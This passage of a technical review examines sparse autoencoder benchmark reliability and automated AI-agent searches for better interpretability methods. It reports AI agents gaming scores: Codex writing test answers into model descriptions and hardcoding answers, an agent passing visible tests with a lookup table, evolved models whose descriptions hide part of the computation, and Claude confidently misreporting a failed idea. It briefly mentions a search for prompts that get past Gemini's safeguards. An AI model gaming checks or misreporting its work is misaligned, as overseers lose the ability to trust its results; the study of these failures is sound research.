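Noise does more damage in a search than in a single comparison because a search picks the highest score. The luckiest of 100 equally good candidates will score about 2.5 standard deviations too high (section 1), and the luckiest of 1,000 will score about 3.2 too high.

For TPP top-50, $2.5 \times 0.021 \approx 0.05$, so the winner would score about 0.147 although its true score was 0.094, an apparent improvement of more than 50%. For sae-probes at *k* = 5, $2.5 \times 0.002 = 0.005$, so the winner would score 0.805 instead of 0.800.

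The lucky score also blocks later progress, because the loop compares each new candidate with it. Suppose the agent next finds a design with a true TPP of 0.115, a real gain of 22%. To beat the record of 0.147, its measured score would have to be about 1.5 standard deviations above its true value, which happens about 6% of the time. The loop would usually reject the better design and record the idea as a failure.

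Requiring every new candidate to win by the smallest reliable difference would prevent most false wins. But for TPP top-50 that difference is 0.083, so a candidate would have to nearly double the score.

### Scores compared with known features

A steady score can still measure the wrong thing, so *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* ran a second test on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, with five designs at seven sparsity levels, and built synthetic versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. The table gives each score's rank correlation with the two measures of feature recovery from section 2. The test could not include Autointerp and RAVEL because they need real text or a real language model.

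| Metric | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, *k* = 16, single features | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, *k* = 16, combinations of features | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP, top-10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, top-500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, top-10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, top-500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing tracked the true directions reasonably well, but its scores saturated. On single features at *k* = 16, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This score would stop guiding a search long before the search had recovered the features.

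TPP at top-10 had essentially no correlation with MCC. The correlation was stronger when the test used rarer features that the SAEs were too small to learn, which suggests that TPP partly measures how an SAE mixes features.

SCR had a more basic problem, which is that it scored some trained SAEs above a perfect one. Chanin built an SAE whose latents had exactly the right directions and strengths for the 4,096 most common features. Even at the usual top-10 setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it. A search that maximized SCR would therefore replace the perfect SAE with a worse one, even if it started from the perfect one.

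One possible explanation is that a perfect dictionary needs only one or two latents to represent the unwanted concept. The test switches off ten regardless, and the extra ones may carry useful information. This could also explain why the correlation turns negative when the test switches off hundreds.

Chanin also tried three variations of the synthetic data, and SCR's correlation with MCC at top-10 ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. This is weaker evidence than the main experiment because each variation had only five trained SAEs, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five can change the correlation by 0.1.

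### Scores during training

The third test followed two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, with an L0 of 50 or 100, through training on 1.5 billion tokens. Reconstruction, sae-probes, sparse probing, autointerp and the average RAVEL score all improved. TPP fell for all four SAEs when the test switched off 50 or more latents, and SCR at top-500 fell too. SCR at top-10 also fell for both BatchTopK SAEs.

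A falling score is not always a sign of a bad metric, although *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* treats it as one. Training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and can make other qualities worse. In one set of runs in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the absorption score, where higher is better, fell from 0.892 after 5 million tokens to 0.809 after 50 million. One would expect this drop if the SAE gradually learned to absorb general concepts into specific ones.

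SCR at top-10 tracked the true features fairly well on synthetic data, so its fall in BatchTopK SAEs may reflect some real harm. At top-500, SCR ranked SAEs backwards on the same synthetic data, so a faulty metric is the more likely explanation for the result at that setting. Karvonen and colleagues focused on top-20 and found that rankings changed at top-500, so they would not have recommended using top-500. But SCR's correlation with MCC on the synthetic data was already negative at top-50, which is within the range where they found consistent rankings.

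Chanin then tested whether the metrics could separate similar SAEs, which a search must do most of the time. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random seeds. The variants differed only in how many nested prefixes each training step used, from one to four. Chanin calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the variant, the seed and the point in training.

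Only seven of 34 scores clearly separated the variants. They were mean squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions, the share of latents that ever fire, sae-probes at *k* = 1 and *k* = 5, and the average RAVEL score. For ordinary sparse probing at *k* = 1, the seed accounted for 71% of the variation and the variant for 5%.

If a search used only the scores that can separate similar SAEs, more than half of them would therefore measure reconstruction or unused latents. The variant with one nested prefix did better on all four of those scores, while the variant with two consistently did better on sae-probes at *k* = 5. Choosing scores for their precision alone would bring back the bias toward reconstruction described in section 2.

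### The reliable metrics ignore the decoder

Chanin judged sae-probes the most reliable metric. It had little noise, rose during training and separated different designs better than any other metric outside the reconstruction group. Its synthetic counterpart, sparse probing, also tracked the true directions. But an experiment in the appendix to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* shows that it has a blind spot that a search could exploit.

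Chanin took a published SAE and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent kept its firing pattern but added another latent's direction. This destroys the reconstruction. Chanin also made a random SAE with the same L0.

| Metric | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
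| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, top-10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, top-10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Probing and autointerp use only the encoder, so the shuffle did not change their scores. An ordinary SAE trains its encoder and decoder together, which is probably why sparse probing still tracked the decoder's directions on synthetic data. An agent that redesigns the encoder could break that link and raise the probing score without improving the directions.

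Of the audited metrics, only RAVEL was both steady and sensitive to the decoder. A search could pair it with sae-probes, but at some layers ordinary SAEs barely beat an edit that changed nothing (section 4). RAVEL is also the slowest test in the suite and covers only cities and Nobel laureates.

### Reducing the noise, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to repeat each evaluation and average the scores. The formula in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* for the smallest reliable difference with $S$ runs of each SAE is

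$$|\Delta|_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/S}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of one run and $t$ is the usual critical value for small samples. Three runs give about $2.3s$ and five give about $1.5s$. (The audit's text gives lower figures, 1.6 and 1.0, which do not follow from the formula.) For TPP top-50, the required difference falls from 0.083 to about 0.05 with three runs and 0.03 with five. More runs cannot fix a metric that ranks SAEs wrongly, so this is most useful for probing and RAVEL.

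Repeated evaluation also doesn't average out differences between training seeds, so the search must retrain promising candidates from new seeds. Each of Chanin's SAEs with about 32,000 latents took three hours to train on 300 million tokens with one H100 GPU. At that rate, training 100 candidates from three seeds each would take 900 GPU-hours at one sparsity level and 5,400 at the six levels that SAEBench uses.

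Evaluating each SAE on the full suite adds 115 minutes on a consumer GPU, after about three hours of setup, according to the documentation for the code, *SAE Bench*. For 100 candidates at six sparsity levels, this would take 1,150 hours, or 48 days on one GPU. Running only sae-probes and the reconstruction scores takes 14 minutes per SAE, which would reduce the total to about six days.

A search can save training runs by retraining only the best candidates. It could train and score all 100 candidates once, then retrain the top five from three new seeds and judge them only on the new scores. At one sparsity level, this takes 115 training runs instead of the 300 needed to train every candidate from three seeds. Luck in the first round cannot affect the new scores, though a good candidate with an unlucky first score may still miss the top five.

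Using more datasets can reduce noise with less computation. At *k* = 1, the standard deviation was 0.009 for ordinary sparse probing and 0.001 for sae-probes, which takes five minutes per SAE instead of three. Chanin attributes the reliability of sae-probes to its larger set of tasks and to tuning each classifier by cross-validation, which tests settings on data held back from training. SCR and TPP use only two datasets each, so the same changes could make them more reliable too.

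Autointerp has a different source of noise because it scores a random sample of latents. Scoring the same latents every time halved its standard deviation, from 0.004 to 0.002. A search cannot reuse the same latents because each new SAE has different ones. It would need a consistent way to choose comparable latents.

### What the suite accepts

According to *SAE Bench*, the code can score any object that has an encode function, a decode function and a few settings. Both functions must work on the same layer's activations.

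SAEBench can already score a few units other than SAE latents. Karvonen and colleagues used it to score individual coordinates of the residual stream, MLP neurons, and the components found by principal component analysis, which picks perpendicular directions with the most variance. All the SAEs beat the residual-stream coordinates on sparse probing, and published SAEs beat all three baselines on autointerp. However, the principal components reconstruct perfectly at an L0 (the number of active units per input) of about 2,300, far outside the range in which researchers usually compare SAEs.

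A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder, but the decoder returns activations from a different point in the network than the encoder reads, so the standard tests would apply their probes to the wrong vectors. Parameter subcomponents split a weight matrix $W$, so together they reproduce $Wx$ rather than $x$. An agent could write a wrapper that supplied the missing functions, but the scores might then reflect the wrapper instead of the method.

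The tests themselves need less than the code demands. Someone could rewrite many of them for other units.

| Metric | What the test needs from a unit | Other units it could score with new code |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | A replacement for part of the network | Neurons, transcoder latents, parameter subcomponents |
| Sparse probing and sae-probes | A strength on each token | Neurons, transcoder latents, parameter subcomponents, polytopes |
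| Autointerp | A rule for when the unit is on | Neurons, transcoder latents, parameter subcomponents, polytopes |
| Absorption | A strength and a direction in the probed activations | Neurons and transcoder latents |
| SCR and TPP | A way to switch the unit off | Neurons, transcoder latents, parameter subcomponents |
| RAVEL | A value to copy from one input to another | Neurons, transcoder latents, parameter subcomponents |
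| Unlearning | A value to reverse when the unit is active | Neurons, transcoder latents, parameter subcomponents |

Polytopes fit the fewest tests. A region can be on or off, which is enough for probing and autointerp, but it has no strength to reverse and no direction to remove. For parameter subcomponents, the main difficulty is running time. SCR and TPP are fast because they work on saved activations without rerunning the language model. Switching off part of a weight matrix would require rerunning at least part of the model for each set of components removed.

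New code would not remove the dependence on human labels. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised tests cover only a small fraction of the concepts in a language model, mostly professions, products, languages, news topics and spelling. A unit that copied information from one word to another might be essential to the network's computation, but it would add nothing to the probing scores if its activity matched none of those labels.

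## Claude's search for better sparse autoencoders

SAEBench scores are noisy and slow to compute, and none of them compares an SAE with known features. SynthSAEBench does, and its scores are quick to compute and have little noise, so it suits an automated search much better. In March 2026, David Chanin told Claude to improve an SAE's scores on SynthSAEBench. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes the result, the clearest example so far of a search for better decompositions. Claude improved the SAE a great deal but did not produce a new kind of component.

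### Two days of research sprints

Chanin ran Claude Opus 4.6 on a server, using the simple loop from section 1. Each pass was a "research sprint" that ended with a written report. The task file included an instruction to look at related fields before starting. Chanin read the reports as they came in and sometimes edited the file's list of ideas, so Claude saw the revised list in the next sprint.

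One training run took about 20 minutes, so a single GPU could complete about 30 runs in a ten-hour night. The best SAE at the start, a Matryoshka SAE, had an F1 of 0.88 and an MCC of 0.78. F1 measures whether latents fire at the right times, and MCC measures how closely their directions match the true ones. By morning F1 had reached 0.95. After another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin, F1 was 0.97 and MCC was 0.84.

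An F1 of 0.97 is about what simple classifiers achieve when trained on the correct labels. Chanin had not thought an SAE could reach that score on this benchmark.

The MCC of 0.84 is also better than it looks, because the SAEs had only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. When Chanin gave a decoder of that size the true feature strengths and trained it to reconstruct the data, its MCC was only about 0.87. Such a decoder can reduce its error by mixing into its directions some of the features that have no latent of their own, which makes the directions slightly wrong even when every latent fires correctly. Claude had therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between 0.78 and 0.87. Chanin doubts that any SAE of this size can go higher without a new kind of reconstruction loss.

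### Five changes and their origins

The final SAE combined five changes.

| Change | What it alters | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|---|
| Falling *k* | The number of active latents during training | An option in Chanin's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
| Detached Matryoshka levels | Which parts of the loss train which latents | An option in Chanin's code, which Chanin also suggested |
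| LISTA encoder | How the SAE chooses its active latents | Claude, adapting a paper from 2010 |
| TERM loss | How much each input counts in training | Claude, adapting a paper on rare concepts |
| Sorting by frequency | Which latents the Matryoshka loss treats as first | Chanin, with Claude writing the code |

Chanin credits LISTA with a few percentage points and calls the effect of TERM very minor, but gives no separate score for each change.

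With **falling *k***, the number of active latents (*k*) starts above its target and decreases steadily to it during training. Anthropic recommends something similar for JumpReLU SAEs, and a reader pointed out that an earlier project, Llama Scope, also lowered *k* during training.

**Detached Matryoshka levels.** A Matryoshka SAE with 4,096 latents might be trained to reconstruct its input from the first 128 latents, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096. The first 128 latents belong to all four groups, so normally all four reconstruction errors affect how they are trained. After this change, only the errors from their own group of 128 and from the full dictionary do.

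**TERM loss.** Ordinary training averages the loss over a batch of $N$ inputs. TERM replaces the average with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TERM}} = \frac{1}{t}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\ell_i}\right)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on input $i$. This gives each input a weight proportional to $e^{t\ell_i}$, so badly reconstructed inputs count for more. Claude used a $t$ of about 0.002. At that setting, an input whose loss is 100 higher than another's gets about 22% more weight. The paper that Claude took this from, *Decoding Dark Matter*, uses the loss to find rare concepts and does not propose it as a general improvement to SAEs.

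**Sorting by frequency.** The Matryoshka loss pushes the most common concepts into the first latents. If latent 3,000 learns a common concept early in training, the SAE has to unlearn it there and relearn it near the front. Sorting the latents by firing frequency before computing the loss avoids this. Latents that never fire go to the back, where only the full reconstruction trains them, and Chanin found that this helps revive them.

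### The LISTA encoder

The change that most impressed Chanin came from a classical method called ISTA, the iterative shrinkage and thresholding algorithm. Given a fixed dictionary $W_D$, ISTA looks for a few latent strengths $h$ that reconstruct an input $x$. It starts with every strength at zero and repeats

$$h_{t+1} = S_\theta\!\left(h_t + \eta\, W_D^\top (x - W_D h_t)\right)$$

The term $x - W_D h_t$ is the part of the input still unexplained. Multiplying it by $W_D^\top$ measures how much it overlaps with each direction in the dictionary, and $\eta$ sets how far the strengths move in response. The function $S_\theta$ then moves every strength toward zero by $\theta$ and sets the smallest ones to zero.

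ISTA can need many steps. In 2010 Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed learned ISTA (LISTA), which treats a small number of steps as the layers of a neural network and trains their matrices. *Algorithm Unrolling* (2019) reports that LISTA reached a given level of performance about 20 times faster than an accelerated version of ISTA.

Because ISTA starts from zero, its first step is just a matrix multiplication followed by a threshold, which is also what an ordinary SAE encoder does. In this sense an SAE takes one step of an algorithm designed to take many. Claude's version adds a single correction:

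$$u_0 = W_E(x - b_D) + b_E, \qquad h_0 = \mathrm{BatchTopK}(u_0)$$

$$u_1 = u_0 + 0.3\, W_E\,(x - b_D - W_D h_0), \qquad h_1 = \mathrm{BatchTopK}(u_1)$$

The SAE encodes the input as usual, reconstructs it, and encodes what is left over. It then adds 30% of this second encoding to the original values and picks the active latents again.

Suppose feature A is present with a strength of 5 and feature B is absent, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.15, which is typical of close neighbours in SynthSAEBench. For simplicity, suppose also that each latent detects exactly the direction it adds, and ignore the biases. Latent A gets a value of 5, and latent B gets $5 \times 0.15 = 0.75$ because of the overlap. If both fire, the reconstruction contains 0.75 too much of B. The correction lowers B's value by 30%, to about 0.53, but A's value by less than 1%. Latent B then stops firing if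 the cut-off is between 0.53 and 0.75. The correction also raises the value of a latent that narrowly missed the cut-off when its feature is present, because the leftover contains that feature.

Chanin and Claude found that using more than three corrections, learning the step size, or giving each step its own matrices raised explained variance but made the latents track the true features less well. Chanin's explanation is that a more powerful encoder can exploit correlations and accidental overlaps, as with Matching Pursuit SAEs (section 2).

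The pseudo-code in Chanin's post suggests another possible reason. ISTA always subtracts the latest reconstruction from the original input, but the pseudo-code subtracts it from the previous leftover. The two methods are identical for one correction, but by the second, the code has subtracted two full reconstructions from one input. If the first reconstruction was perfect, the second correction lowers every active latent's value by about 30% when it should change nothing. If the code that Claude ran contains the same line, the experiment is weak evidence against using more ISTA steps.

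The choice of fitness function mattered because a search that maximised explained variance would have kept adding steps, whereas F1 was higher with a single weak step.

The idea was less original than it first seemed to Chanin, who had not heard of LISTA. The original LISTA assumes the dictionary is already known, and Chanin was surprised that Claude could train the dictionary and the encoder together. But *Learned Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2017) already mentions a LISTA autoencoder, and *Learned Greedy Method (LGM)* (2020) describes one that learns its dictionary along with its other parameters. Chanin thinks the idea would probably be obvious to an expert in both SAEs and classical dictionary learning. Claude had the advantage of knowing both fields, or at least knowing where to look.

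### A second search that passed the classifiers

The earlier group of Claude agents mentioned in section 1 belonged to Bart Bussmann, first author of the paper that introduced Matryoshka SAEs to language models, and reached an F1 of 0.989. Their method, leave-one-out refinement, changes only how a trained SAE is used. For each active latent, it computes

$$s_i = w_i^\top (x - \hat{x}) + a_i \|w_i\|^2$$

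where $w_i$ is the latent's direction, $a_i$ is its strength and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. This is the overlap between the latent's direction and whatever the *other* latents leave unexplained. If $s_i$ is below a threshold, the method switches the latent off.

In the example above, the other latents leave nothing for latent B to explain, so its score is 0 and it switches off. Latent A scores about 4.9 and stays on. In practice, the method removed about a third of all active latents and needs only one extra calculation for each input.

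An F1 of 0.989 is higher than the 0.974 of the classifiers trained on the correct labels, so the classifiers' score was not an upper limit. Each classifier detects one feature from a weighted sum of the activations, whereas leave-one-out refinement can first subtract the other features that interfere with that feature.

The higher F1 does not mean that the dictionary improved, because refinement does not change any of its directions and so cannot change the MCC. A search could also exploit how F1 is calculated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score each latent against the true feature that matches it best, and several latents may share the same feature. A dictionary full of copies of a few easily detected features could therefore have a very high F1. MCC prevents this by pairing every latent with a different feature, so a search on this benchmark should reward both F1 and MCC.

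### What happened on language models

Chanin then tried to confirm the improvements on language models with SAEBench, but the results were unclear. The scores were noisy and often conflicted, with TPP rising while SCR fell. The LISTA encoder seemed to break at 0.3, the setting that had worked best on synthetic data. At lower settings, Chanin could not tell its effect from noise. He thinks sorting by frequency is almost certainly an improvement, but he has not proved it.

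Chanin does not explain why LISTA failed, but step size is a plausible reason. ISTA is only guaranteed to converge if the step size $\eta$ is small enough, and the limit gets lower as the dictionary's directions overlap more. Dictionaries for language models usually have more than 4,096 latents, and related concepts often have similar directions, so a step that is safe on SynthSAEBench could easily be too large for these dictionaries.

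The disagreement between TPP and SCR now looks unimportant, because Chanin's own audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, rejected both metrics two months later. Most of the other scores don't separate similar SAEs well, so Claude's changes might have helped without SAEBench detecting it. The inconclusive tests are therefore poor evidence about whether the changes helped.

If a high-end GPU costs $3 an hour, a run on SynthSAEBench costs about $1. By Chanin's estimate in section 1, properly checking one idea on a language model costs at least as much as trying a thousand ideas on synthetic data.

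Testing reconstruction takes much less compute, and the Sakana AI search from section 5 ran directly on language models. Lange and colleagues started the search from TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M and an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. Its task was to improve reconstruction at fixed sparsity, preserve the model's behaviour and keep latents in use. Each run had 20 rounds, with up to an hour on two GPUs per round.

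In the run whose write-up an automated reviewer rated highest, Claude Opus 5 replaced the encoder with two rounds of subtracting and re-encoding, followed by four learned refinement steps. Reconstruction error on held-out data was 29–54% lower than with matching TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but training took about 40 times as long. Lange and colleagues say the gain does not establish that the SAE became easier to interpret.

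Both searches improved the encoder by feeding the unexplained part of the input back into it. The search scored on F1 added only one weak correction, while the one scored on reconstruction added six extra stages. The experiments differed in too many ways for a fair comparison, but this is the difference one would expect from the two fitness functions.

### Whether the loop climbed noise

One reader of Chanin's post objected that many gains from automated research are probably noise, because an agent can try far more ideas than a person and keep whichever happens to score best. The reader cited Andrej Karpathy's language-model search, where the last recorded improvement came from changing the random seed.

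The objection drew on the reader's experience of such a search. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Google DeepMind, describes small classifiers that read Gemini's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team looked for better classifier designs using AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far. The search tested about 2,500 designs.

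The search used only the error on a validation set to compare designs. The team measured the winning designs on test data that shared no prompts with the validation set and included new conditions, such as very long prompts. The weighted test error fell from 3.53% for the starting design to 2.53%, which the team estimated was about half of the possible improvement. This result matched the best designs that the researchers had made by hand, but the improvement was smaller than expected from the validation scores. Kramár and colleagues attribute a large early drop in validation error to "climbing randomness", meaning that some random seeds happened to score well on the validation set.

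They reduced the noise by training each candidate from several seeds. They also simulated the search with made-up improvements and measurement noise to see whether more repeats would be worthwhile. They also had a problem with the score in a related search for prompts that would get past Gemini's safeguards. It counted a missing reply as a success, so AlphaEvolve sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server.

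Chanin agreed that much of this research optimizes for noise and that his own experiment probably did too. But he said that even if 90% of the results are noise, the search is worthwhile if the other 10% contain a real insight or prompt a person to have one.

That reply may concede too much. For most designs on SynthSAEBench, the spread between random seeds was too small to see on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's charts. Even if the standard deviation of F1 were 0.005, the luckiest of 100 equally good candidates would score only about 0.013 above their average. The actual gain was 0.09, so luck cannot explain most of it. Luck could explain a very small improvement, such as the one from the TERM loss.

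The greater risk is that Claude tuned its SAE too closely to one synthetic model. The benchmark can generate unlimited new data, so an SAE cannot score well by memorising examples. But the feature directions, hierarchy and firing frequencies stay fixed, and an agent can tune every setting to suit them. Chanin suspects this happened, and the failure of the 0.3 setting on language models is consistent with that.

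The natural held-out test is a different synthetic model. Chanin planned to build a set of them with varied properties, and a reader suggested having a second Claude look for properties that make the first one's designs fail. Broad comparisons seem to carry over to other synthetic models, because Matryoshka SAEs still had the best features when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, firing rates and hierarchy. Finely tuned settings may not carry over as well.

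Claude also made mistakes that no held-out score would reveal. In one sprint, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea did not work. It found the error only when Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. In a search where nobody read the reports, the idea would have been wrongly recorded as a failure and might never have been tried again.

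Other agents have the same weakness. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents search a trained SAE for the latent that best matched a given concept. The agents could design tests that ruled out misleading candidates, but they often misinterpreted the measurements.

### Why the search did not find a new unit

All five changes, and leave-one-out refinement, fail section 1's test for a new unit. They alter the training schedule, the loss or the way the SAE selects its latents, but the parts are still learned directions. The LISTA encoder comes closest to changing this, because whether one latent fires depends on which others fire. The same is true of Matching Pursuit SAEs, which are also variants.

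One explanation is that Chanin asked for better SAEs, the code implemented SAEs, and three of the five changes came from Chanin's code or suggestions. Claude also tended to keep building on the first things that worked, and needed some nudging to try completely different ideas. Chanin suspects that seeing its earlier sprints biased Claude, and proposes hiding them or generating ideas in a separate session. Lange and colleagues built a similar remedy into their system, which can periodically clear its memory of past attempts while keeping the best program.

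Different instructions might have made Claude more adventurous, but the scores would still have favoured directions. Because SynthSAEBench builds its data from known directions, an SAE with the right directions and the right firing pattern scores 1 on both MCC and F1, which is the maximum. Another kind of unit can at best equal that score, and most could not even come close:

- The coordinates of the data vectors, which stand in for neurons here, are directions too, but the true features are unrelated to them. Each of the 768 coordinates would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with its closest feature, so their MCC would be about 0.15.
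- A polytope, or region of activation space, can be on or off, so it could have an F1. It has no single direction to compare with the true ones, so it could not have an MCC.
- A parameter subcomponent would get no score, because there are no weights to split.

These results follow from the benchmark's data, which the experimenter generates from a dictionary of directions. Even an agent with complete freedom and unlimited time would end up with such a dictionary. The results would therefore not show that neurons, regions or pieces of weight matrices are poor ways to describe a language model.

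The benchmark suits its original purpose. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present it as a minimum requirement for SAEs, because a design that cannot recover linear directions from data made of them is unlikely to work on a real network. That reasoning holds for SAEs because they assume that features are directions, but a method that assumes something else could fail on SynthSAEBench and still describe a real network well. A search that used the benchmark as a first filter would discard such a method before testing it on a real network.

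Data with different ground-truth features could reward a different unit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add features that lie along curves or surfaces, as the days of the week might lie around a circle. An SAE would need several latents to cover one such feature, so a method whose parts were whole curves could do better. They warn that scoring SAEs on such data is difficult. Even with such data, the search would only recover a unit that the experimenter had already thought of and built in.

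Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suggest making synthetic data under several theories of what features are, then checking which theory's data makes SAEs train most like they do on language models. That could provide evidence about which answer key is realistic, although people would still have to propose the theories.

The Sakana search used real language models, which have no ground-truth features to score against, and it still produced an SAE variant, so removing the ground truth is not enough to find new units. Its task, like Chanin's, asked for a better SAE, and it scored how well the SAE reconstructed activations. In Chanin's experiment, the task and the ground-truth features both favored methods that represent features as directions, and either alone would probably have been enough to produce such a method. A search for new units would have to change both the instructions and the score.

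## A search rewarded for models that a language model can simulate

Chanin's search could check its results against the known features of synthetic data. A search on real data has to measure interpretability another way. One option is to test simulatability, which is whether a reader can predict what a model will do from a description of it. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), coding agents optimised simulatability directly, with a language model as the reader.

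The Agentic-imodels system is the closest completed case to a search for decompositions, although its agents design regression models rather than decompose networks. These models predict a number, such as a house price, from the columns of a table.

### Two scores for every candidate

Each candidate is Python code that fits a model to data, makes predictions and prints a description of the fitted model. Almost any kind of model can do these three things, so the scoring interface restricts candidates much less than SAEBench's, which requires an encoder and a decoder.

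The first score is prediction error on 65 datasets. For each dataset, a script ranks the candidate against all the other models, then averages the ranks across datasets and scales the average so that 0 is best and 1 is worst. The second score is the share of test questions that GPT-4o answers correctly from the printed description alone.

In one example, a script generates data from $y = 3x_0 + 2x_1$ plus some noise, with a third column, $x_2$, that has no effect. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, fits the data and prints

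$$y = 2.98x_0 + 1.97x_1 + 0.03x_2 + 0.01$$

GPT-4o is given this and asked for the model's prediction when $x_0 = 2$ and the other columns are 0. The correct answer is $2.98 \times 2 + 0.01 = 5.97$, and the script accepts any value close enough to it.

GPT-4o passed three of the four tests in this example. It failed the one that required working backwards from a prediction of 8.50 to the value of $x_0$. The equation gives $(8.50 - 0.01)/2.98 \approx 2.85$, although the paper gives 2.18, which does not fit the printed equation. The description contains everything needed, but the reader has to do some algebra. A decision tree makes such questions easier because it shows its possible predictions at the ends of its branches. The score therefore depends on how easy a description is to use as well as on what it contains.

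### Nine runs and 467 models

Singh and colleagues wrote 200 tests. The search used 43 of them as development tests, and the team held out the other 157.

A loop like the one in section 1 ran nine times, using Claude Code and Codex at several levels of reasoning effort. The prompt told agents to build new models instead of importing known ones and tuning their settings, and not to simply write out the answers to the tests. It also included the instruction "BE CREATIVE!"

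The nine runs produced 467 models, which the team compared with 16 standard ones. The table shows a selection, with interpretability measured on the held-out tests.

| Model | Designed by | Prediction rank (lower is better) | Share of held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, a neural network for tables | People | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| HingeEBM | Claude | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | Codex | 0.36 | 0.80 |
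| HingeGAM | Claude | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Ordinary linear regression | People | 0.60 or worse | 0.69 |

HingeEBM predicted almost as well as TabPFN and passed four times as many tests. Its pass rate was 0.71, compared with 0.69 for linear regression, a difference of only about three tests out of 157, so its advantage over linear regression was nearly all in predictive accuracy. TeacherStudentRuleSpline passed about 17 more tests than linear regression and also predicted better.

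The evolved models also seemed to help with real data analysis. *BLADE* (2024) is a benchmark of research questions with datasets and reference answers from expert analysts. Singh and colleagues gave four AI data-analysis systems a package of ten evolved models, and the systems' average scores rose by between 8% and 73%. The strongest system gained least, as it already scored 8.1 out of 10. Pointing the systems instead to established packages of interpretable models made little difference.

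On a mortgage lending dataset, HingeEBM's printed coefficients showed a small effect of gender, and one system's score rose from 4.6 to 8.6. But GPT-4o graded the analyses, and the experiment compared whole packages. It does not show that a model with a higher simulatability score is more useful.

### Models that printed the answers

Some evolved models did well on the development tests and much worse on the held-out ones. Singh and colleagues often found answers to the development tests written into these models' descriptions, despite the instruction in the prompt. The worst cases came from Codex at its highest effort level.

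Held-out tests expose this kind of cheating because a memorised answer doesn't help with a new question. After the team excluded the suspect models, the two scores correlated at 0.65 across 228 models. This figure is somewhat inflated because the team identified suspects by the gap between the two scores, and removing the models with the largest gaps raises the correlation.

A gap between development and held-out scores can also arise without cheating. The two sets contain very different mixtures of questions, although the paper describes the split as random. Only 2 of the 43 development tests ask for the input that would produce a given prediction, compared with 26 of the 157 held-out tests. A model whose description makes such questions hard would therefore score worse on the held-out tests.

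*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behaviour in a search for code that matches speech transcripts to verses of the Quran. Codex wrote between 19 and 41 verse numbers into its final program in each of three runs, and Claude wrote none. The scoring script made this easy by printing the expected answer after every mistake.

The team then hid the expected answers, added held-out data, told the agents about that data and isolated the runs from one another. Codex stopped memorising answers, but because the team made all four changes at once, it is unclear which of them mattered. Codex's code matched and divided held-out recitations more accurately than Claude's, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121, so an agent that games a score may still have found a good method.

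Singh and colleagues suggest a similar protection, in which agents submit models to a scoring service and never see the questions. A longer search does not replace this protection. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible and hidden tests, and the gap between the two scores did not disappear as the search went on. One agent used a 2,900-line lookup table to pass the visible tests for a compiler.

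### Descriptions that leave out part of the model

HingeEBM's description omits part of its computation, although it does not print answers. HingeEBM first fits a sum of straight lines and hinges, which are lines that bend at a threshold. If this leaves enough variation unexplained, it fits a second model to the errors, an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a flexible curve for each column. The prediction uses both models, but the description shows only the first, simplified to one slope per column.

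Singh and colleagues give an example in which the effect of $x_2$ has a slope of 1.5 above zero and 0.3 below it. HingeEBM printed

$$y = 1.97x_0 + 0.52x_1 + 1.54x_2 - 0.12$$

If $x_2 = -2$ and the other columns are 0, this equation gives about $-3.2$, but the true value is $-0.6$. According to the paper, the hidden EBM captures the bend, so the model's actual prediction should be close to the true value. The description is also headed "Ridge Regression", although HingeEBM contains no ridge regression.

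Agents arrived at this design in several separate runs. SmartAdditive, another of Claude's models, prints a single slope for a column only when a straight line fits that column's effect well, and a table of values otherwise. On the same data, its table showed the bend in $x_2$. HybridGAM uses the same style of description, but its prediction also includes a hidden random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees.

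| Model | Hidden part | Prediction rank | Share of held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartAdditive | None | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| HybridGAM | Random forest | 0.29 | 0.68 |

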